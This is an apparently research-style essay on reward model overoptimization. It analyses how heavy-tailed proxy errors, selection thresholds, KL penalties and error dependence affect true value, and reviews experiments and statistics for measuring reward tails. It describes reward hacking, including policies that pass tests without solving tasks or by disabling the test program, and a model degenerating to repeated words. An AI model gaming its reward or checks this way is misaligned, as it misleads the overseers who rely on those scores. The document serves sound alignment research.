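True value peaks at the crossover, 3.4 of its standard deviations above the mean. Just past the crossover, it is no higher than at u = 50, which takes only 1.25 nats to reach. Reaching u = 10,000 takes 100 nats, but true value there is the same as at u = 5.

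These stages follow from an exact identity, a form of Tweedie's formula. If V is Gaussian and independent of the error, the mean of V given U = u is s² times the slope of −log f at u, where f is the density of U. The mean of V therefore falls as u increases wherever −log f is concave. At the crossover, −log f has a corner where its slope drops, and the mean of V drops by s² times that amount.

Below the crossover, knowing the score reduces the standard deviation of V from 22.4 to 15.8. Far above it, the standard deviation is back at about 22.4, so a very high score is less informative about an output's quality than a moderate one.

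The table is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the values for any particular reward. In the running example, 21 components are enough to give nσ² = 500. With so few, the choice of which component jumps and the factor in front of the Gaussian exponential together amount to about 5 nats, and the first Cramér correction is larger than the leading term, so true value would peak earlier and decline gradually. If both variances are 1,000 times larger, which takes about 21,000 components, the crossover is at u = 15,000 and 112.5 nats, and V falls there from 7,500 to 2,500. The same corrections then lower the crossover by only about 8%.

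How much V loses, and how quickly, depends strongly on α. The last two columns apply far above the crossover. They give the factor by which u, or the number of nats, must grow to halve the remaining gain.

| α | Fraction of the gain left just above the crossover | Factor in u | Factor in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1,024 | 512 |

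For α = 0.9, V keeps most of its gain at the crossover and then loses it so slowly that the limit in Theorem 5 has little practical meaning.

The average true value follows different paths for other heavy-tailed errors. For a power-law error and a uniform V, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that it rises and then falls sharply to its original level. For a lognormal error, their numerical results show a rise, a fall and a second, higher rise. They warn that the computation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because a lognormal error is subexponential and by Theorem 5 the average must return to 1/2.

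### A penalty instead of a threshold

The drop in true value is specific to threshold selection and its approximation, best-of-N. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the tilt exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, each is therefore tilted separately, and the mean of a Gaussian V rises by s²/β regardless of the error's distribution. Lowering β then never reduces true value, provided a cap on the components keeps the optimum finite.

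The errors can still use up nearly the whole budget. In the running example with 1,000 components, a cap of 10,000 and s² = 500, lowering β from 110 to 95 raises the divergence from about 10 nats to about 100,000, because almost every component moves to its cap. The gain in V rises only from 4.5 to 5.3.

In this example, threshold selection does better with 10 nats, gaining about 14. With 100 nats it does worse, at 2.5 compared with 4.7, because it is past the crossover.

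Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded, the average true value under a KL penalty grows without limit as β tends to 0. Capped errors are light-tailed, so the theorem applies here. But a gain of 75 would require β below 7, and every component reaches its cap at a much higher β.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* shows that a Rényi penalty replaces the exponential tilt with a truncated power of the reward, which gives extreme errors much less extra weight. The paper's guarantee bounds the proxy reward but not V.

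### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is the most doubtful assumption here. Kwa and colleagues say that real rewards seem to violate it, and that intuitive ways of relaxing it lead to false statements. In their counterexample, V is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both tails are light and the error averages zero at every value of V, yet a high threshold selects outputs with V between −1 and 1, because only those have errors.

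The limit of E[V | U ≥ t] is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because within that range a higher V still makes the threshold easier to reach, by a factor that grows with t. The counterexample still works, since this conditional mean stays bounded, whereas under independence it would grow without bound. The limit would be 0 if the variance of the error peaked at V = 0.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves the general version for a bounded true value V and Gaussian errors whose variance depends on V. As the threshold rises, V approaches the value at which the error variance is largest. If poor outputs have the noisiest scores, the selected outputs are therefore worse than random ones. The variance matters more than V because it changes the log-probability of a high score t by order t², while V changes it only by order t.

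With correct and incorrect answers in place of a continuous V, the turning point has a simple formula. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume Gaussian scores, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. If μ_c is above μ_w but σ_w is above σ_c, best-of-N accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

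N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000 samples. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, it is only 7.

The same reasoning applies to jumps. Suppose α = 1/2 and the error has q = 1 for good outputs and q = 0.9 for poor ones. An error of 100 is then 2.7 times as likely in a poor output as in a good one, and an error of 10,000 is 22,000 times as likely. Even if only one output in a thousand is poor, about 96% of the outputs with an error of 10,000 are poor. If good outputs have the smaller q instead, the outputs with large enough errors are mostly good.

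In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case for dependence between the error and the true value V, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every V, but its power-law tail is slightly heavier when V is lower. The average true value then falls to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

Correlation alone does less damage when V and X are jointly Gaussian. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, find that V then receives the share

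(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

of a large proxy gain, where a is the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. With c = 0 this is the share s²/Σ² from before. They assume that a exceeds b, which makes the share positive. Without that assumption it can be negative: for a = 500, b = 2,000 and c = −750, every 4 units of proxy gain cost 1 unit of true value.

In their heavy-tailed example, V is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when V is small. Selecting for a high proxy drives V to zero, its minimum. The average of V is close to the fraction of outputs selected, whatever the tail's exponent, so the exponent makes little difference at equal selection pressure. At a given proxy score, V is lower when the tail is lighter, which appears to contradict the idea that heavier tails are worse, but a lighter tail also makes that score rarer.

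### Overoptimization in experiments

In overoptimization, the proxy keeps rising while true value falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Kwa and colleagues, however, found that rewards look light-tailed, and true value would not fall if the error were light-tailed and independent of it. They therefore think the error depended on true value, perhaps because optimizing for a high error brings out features that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, stronger search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or the reward models in the 2023 experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they examined.

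A decline in true value therefore does not by itself identify a jump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an imperfect proxy that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true value can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

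Experiments with artificial errors show the predicted rise and fall. Kwa and colleagues drew the true value V and the error X independently, gave V twice the standard deviation of X in most cases, and selected the best of N samples, with N up to 65,536. With a Gaussian error, V rose throughout. With heavy-tailed lognormal or Student-t errors, V rose and then declined in five of six combinations, with the peak at N between about 100 and 1,000. With an error so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably above zero.

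They also trained a small language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed term that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The model first wrote reasonable text that used the word somewhat too often. Later its text was mostly "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. They had switched off reward clipping, which would have prevented this.

For a moderately heavy tail, the decline may come too late for an experiment to detect. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, V is bounded and the errors have Student-t distributions, whose tails fall like x^(−ν). For ν up to 6, true value declined within 512 samples at every level of correlation they tried. For ν = 30, it was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually return to its mean. The factor N^(−1/ν) governs this return, and at N = 512 it is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

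With stretched-exponential errors, the remaining gain in V falls even more slowly. The largest of N errors grows like (log N)^(1/α), so in the single-jump regime the remaining gain falls like (log N)^(−(1−α)/α). Going from a thousand samples to a million halves the gain for α = 1/2 but lowers it by only 7% for α = 0.9.

Gui and colleagues also prove that if two reward models give the same average true value at every score rank except in the top fraction δ, their best-of-N results differ by at most Nδ times the range of V. In the worked example, the probability of landing above the crossover is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. For a comparable bounded V, whatever happens above the crossover therefore changes the best-of-100 result by at most 0.13% of the range.

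With real reward models, Gui and colleagues found few declines on a public collection of scored answers, all in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they showed one reward model only the answers, and accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. When they masked the question but kept the usual format, the decline was no longer statistically significant. The unfamiliar format seems to have caused the errors more than the missing information did.

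Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable scores. Their Gaussian theory predicts that accuracy declines with more samples under this condition, and it did in some of these settings. Dependence between error and correctness is enough to explain the decline here, without a heavy tail.

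Even a bounded error can have this effect if it falls on the best outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reverses the ranking of either the best or the worst few percent of outputs. When the ranking of the best is reversed, the win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses at a larger one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that the training path also matters, because a bad output with only a mediocre proxy reward can delay training by keeping the policy near it.

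Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, recommend best-of-N for light-tailed rewards and more cautious selection for heavy-tailed ones. Their division differs from the one in Theorems 5 and 6 because they call a tail heavy when many outputs score close to the maximum reward. They also scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a single huge error cannot occur in their model.

True value can also stay flat without a jump. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy built from surface features of the text. The proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This resembles the limit in Theorem 5, but every surface feature shifted substantially in the rewarded direction. That fits a collective deviation in which V gains almost nothing, even below the crossover, because it accounts for very little of the proxy's variance.

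These theories of proxy error treat the error as a single variable. They support the return to the mean for heavy-tailed errors and show that dependence easily overrides it. They do not test the sudden drop at the crossover, because that drop occurs only when the error has many components.

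## What measured reward tails can and cannot show

In the theory so far, the tail of the error determines whether one large jump can overtake many small errors. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure such tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha.

They gathered three kinds of evidence:

- Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens.
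- Starling scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 2 7B-chat had generated after five random opening tokens.
- An adversarial search, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, spent 1,000 iterations replacing tokens in 133-token inputs to raise Starling's score.

They plotted the sampled scores on Q-Q plots, which compare the sorted scores with the quantiles of a reference distribution and give a straight line if the shapes match. The Pythia model's scores on random text were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on Llama's text were also close to normal, and the upper tail of Starling's scores fell faster than an exponential.

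Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier in the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues judged the scores consistent with a light tail based on a second statistic, the Hill estimator, which was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere.

The highest score the adversarial search found was only 2.24, on an input with a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama. A policy that produces this input 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward is less than 0.03 above Llama's. Kwa and colleagues note that conditioning on a high reward would raise the average far more for the same divergence. They conclude that the rewards look light-tailed, but add that they searched only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

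### What the Hill estimator measures

The Hill estimator takes the k largest of N observations, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail x^(−p) it approaches 1/p, so a stable value of 0.20 would mean p = 5.

For a stretched exponential, the Hill estimate is about 1/(α log(N/k)), which tends to zero as the sample grows, as it does for a Gaussian. Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2023), in *Improvements in the estimation of the Weibull tail coefficient*, group all tails in which −log P(X ≥ x) grows roughly like a power of x into one class with an extreme-value index of zero. They call the whole class light-tailed, although its members with α below 1 are heavy-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition.

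The table gives the calculated value of the Hill estimate in a large sample, for different fractions of the data.

| Tail | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law x^(−5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| exp(−√x) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| exp(−x) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

All four tails can produce a value of 0.20 at some depth. The trend across depths is more informative, but the top 0.01% of 30,000 scores is only three scores.

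The Hill estimate also depends on where zero lies. *Size matters* describes a stock-market Hill plot that never stabilises, and suggests that the tail may either fall faster than any power law or follow a power law that is not centred at zero. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers have no natural zero, since adding a constant to every score leaves every comparison unchanged. But adding two standard deviations to Gaussian scores lowers the Hill estimate for the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.07.

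### Estimating α

For a stretched exponential, log(−log P(X ≥ x)) is close to log q + α log x, so its plot against log x has slope α. A Gaussian has α = 2, but its slope is only 1.25 at two standard deviations and 1.63 at four. For the power law x^(−5), the slope is 5 divided by the depth, −log P(X ≥ x), so it falls from 1.1 at 4.6 nats to 0.5 at 10 nats. The slope for exp(−√x) is also 0.5 at 10 nats, and at every other depth.

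A short stretch of the tail therefore cannot distinguish a stretched exponential from a power law. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* found that both families fitted the far tails of stock returns well, and that above a high enough threshold the data could not tell them apart.

Statisticians have also developed estimators for θ = 1/α, the Weibull tail coefficient. *Comparison of Weibull tail-coefficient estimators* (Gardes and Girard, 2011) studies a family of estimators that divide the Hill estimate by a number depending on N and k. The simplest choice for this number is 1/log(N/k). Another is the Hill estimate expected for exp(−x), given in the third row of the table above.

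With the top 1% of a large sample, the simplest version of the estimator gives α = 0.59 for exp(−√x) and 1.67 for a Gaussian, while the other version gives 0.50 and 1.41. Both clearly distinguish the two tails, but neither recovers the Gaussian's true value of 2. The relative standard error is about 1/√k, or 6% for k = 300, but the bias may shrink only with the logarithm of the sample size. In simulations with 500 observations per sample, Gardes and Girard found that the best version depended on the distribution. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues try to reduce the bias by replacing the Hill estimator's average with other kinds of mean.

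Distinguishing α = 0.9 from α = 1 is much harder, because the difference is not much larger than the standard error and the bias can be just as large. An exponential Q-Q plot hardly helps, because its slope rises by only 18% between 2.3 and 10 nats for α = 0.9, whereas it more than quadruples for α = 0.5.

The scores that Kwa and colleagues collected would support a rough estimate of α, but they don't report one.

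### How deep a sample reaches

The largest of 30,000 independent scores has a surprisal of about log 30,000, or 10.3 nats, and the largest of 16,000 has about 9.7 nats. If the crossover from many small deviations to one large jump occurs at a higher surprisal, the sample shows only the collective regime, in which a sum of heavy-tailed components looks nearly Gaussian.

The running example with 1,000 components shows how misleading a measured tail can be. Each component has a kurtosis of 70, but their sum has 3.07, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. At the edge of a sample of 30,000, the Cramér correction makes the sum exceed a Gaussian by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to see in a Q-Q plot. The leading estimate of the crossover is 32.5 nats, far beyond the range of such a sample.

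With 100 components, the leading estimate is 15.1 nats. Any of the 100 could be the one that jumps, which lowers the surprisal of a jump by about 4 nats, so a sample of 30,000 might be barely large enough to contain the first jumps.

An estimate of α from the total can therefore be close to the Gaussian value even when every component has α = 1/2, so the estimators need to be applied to the components instead. If the components have similar distributions, pooling them also extends the sample further into the tail. With 1,000 components each, 30,000 outputs provide 30 million values, which reach tail probabilities of about e⁻¹⁷, or 17 nats.

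Estimating how likely still larger errors are requires extrapolation. Gardes and Girard estimate the size of a value at a depth of t nats by multiplying the threshold for the top k observations by

(t/log(N/k))^θ.

In the running example, the jump at the crossover for 1,000 components is 832, at a depth of 28.8 nats. Extrapolating to that depth from the top 1% of 30,000 absolute values multiplies the threshold by 39. The standard-error formula gives about 21%, but it assumes that the same tail continues far beyond the data, which we can't check with any estimator.

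### The reward and its error

The proxy U = V + X can have a light tail when the error X has a heavy one, but only if V is also heavy-tailed and the two offset each other. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible but unusual, so they regard a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of a light-tailed error.

A reward model that overlooked rare disasters could make large errors that do not appear in the upper tail of the reward. For example, an output with a true value of −1,000 and an ordinary score has an error of about 1,000. Selecting for high scores would not particularly favour such outputs. Conversely, a heavy-tailed reward may come from accurate scoring of a heavy-tailed true value.

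Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct measurement. All wrong answers have the same true value, so their scores differ only because of error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers above each score. If the curve keeps getting steeper, the error tail is lighter than exponential; if it flattens towards a slope of zero, the tail is heavy.

The number of answers per prompt again limits how far into the tail the data reach. The 256 answers per problem in the mathematics experiments reach a depth of 5.5 nats, and the 32 answers per prompt in the public collection reach only 3.5. Pooling many prompts reaches further but can make the tail look heavier than it is for any one prompt. If scores are Gaussian for every prompt but their standard deviation varies between prompts, the most variable prompts supply most of the extreme scores. Best-of-N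 compares answers to a single prompt, so it depends on the tail for that prompt.

The source of the text also matters. A KL budget measures distance from the base policy, so the relevant tail is the one for that policy's outputs. Random tokens are a poor substitute for these outputs, so Kwa and colleagues give more weight to Starling's scores on Llama's text. But Llama produced that text by continuing five random tokens, and it may still differ from answers to users' questions.

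A tail exponent depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing Gaussian scores r with sign(r)|r|^8 keeps the outputs in the same order, so best-of-N chooses the same ones, but the tail exponent falls from 2 to 1/4. A heavy reward tail alone therefore implies nothing about true value under best-of-N. The theorems on true value apply only on a scale where the proxy equals V plus an error with the assumed properties.

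### Rewards with a maximum

A reward with a maximum has no tail in the sense used here, because P(U ≥ x) is zero for every x above the maximum. Every language reward model with a limited input length has a maximum, since it has only finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

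Measuring the tail doesn't help with a pass/fail reward, which has only two values, but a policy can still exploit the reward's errors. Suppose that one output in 10,000 solves a programming task and passes the tests, while one in 100 passes without solving it. Selecting outputs that pass takes 4.6 nats, and 99% of them are wrong. This still raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, but selecting on the reward can't raise it further because all passing outputs score the same. A policy that produces only false passes also gets a perfect score and takes about 4.6 nats. No error exceeds 1, and these results don't depend on α.

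If a reward adds up 1,000 pass/fail checks, each check can add only a small error. A large total error therefore requires many false passes, which either occur separately or share a cause, such as an output that disables the test program.

Limiting a reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range. Real financial returns are heavy-tailed, but the system has no incentive to distinguish large losses from enormous ones.

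### Evidence since 2024

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of α for the scores of a language reward model or for their errors. Recent papers provide less direct evidence.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. A histogram and Q-Q plot show the same for the paper's own small reward model. To study heavy tails, the experimenters had to create them by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. If the original scores are Gaussian, these powers give tail exponents of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

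They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed rewards and used a stronger reward model to estimate true value. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, while the transformed reward generally kept rising. Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 prevented the collapse. The experiment gives evidence about how a heavy tail affects training, but it doesn't measure how often real rewards have one.

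In a second experiment, heavier tails arose without any transformation. The experimenters trained a policy to find token sequences that a recent reward model scored highly, whether or not they made sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, as measured by the average of e^(sU) over the sampled rewards U. This average is always finite in a finite sample, so it cannot establish that the tail is heavy in the formal sense. The rewards also came from a policy trained to exploit the model, so they don't show the tail under the base policy. But the result suggests that a weak search, like the one in 2024, can miss high scores that a trained policy finds.

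Yano and colleagues, whose samples reach an unusual depth of 9.2 nats, propose a rule for estimating when further sampling becomes harmful. The rule fits two Gaussians to the unlabelled scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It therefore uses the bulk of the scores to predict their extremes. If the true tails are stretched-exponential, means and variances alone are not enough to do this.

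### A feasible test

A direct test needs a reward with separate components, such as a long marking scheme, and a reliable way to check each component's score. A reward with about 100 components would be more useful than one with 1,000, because its crossover is easier to reach.

The first step is to generate about a million outputs for one prompt from a fixed base policy. Yano and colleagues scored even more, nearly 29 million answers in all. Keeping only the highest-scoring fraction f of the outputs gives a KL divergence of −log f without any training, so the top 1,000 of a million correspond to 6.9 nats and the top ten to 11.5.

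The next step is to estimate α, q and the variance from the errors of individual components, then calculate where the crossover should be. Checking every score would take a lot of work, but a random sample of outputs can be used to estimate the variance. Estimating the tail requires checking the highest scores for each component.

We can then track the total error and the largest component's share of it as f decreases. If the 100 components behave like those in the running example, the leading formulas predict that the largest one supplies roughly 70 to 80% of the error in the top ten outputs. The budget calculation also predicts that the error will start to grow faster than √KL. The table shows how the main alternatives would differ.

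| Cause of large errors | Error as KL grows | Largest component's share | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small deviations | Grows like √KL | Small | Most components contribute a little |
| One jump | Like √KL at first, then faster | Rises towards 1 | The component varies between outputs |
| One component with a heavier tail | May speed up early | Rises towards 1 | Usually the same component |
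| Shared cause | May speed up | Small | Many components are high together |
| Components with a maximum | Like √KL at first, then roughly linear | Small | Several components are at the maximum |

Shuffling can check for shared causes of error. It randomly reassigns each component's errors among the outputs, which preserves each component's error distribution but removes any dependence between components. If the real totals have a much heavier tail than the shuffled ones, the components tend to fail on the same outputs.

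If the error still grows like √KL in the top ten outputs and no component dominates, the crossover probably lies beyond 11.5 nats. A finite sample cannot rule out a later change, as Gui and colleagues prove for best-of-N.
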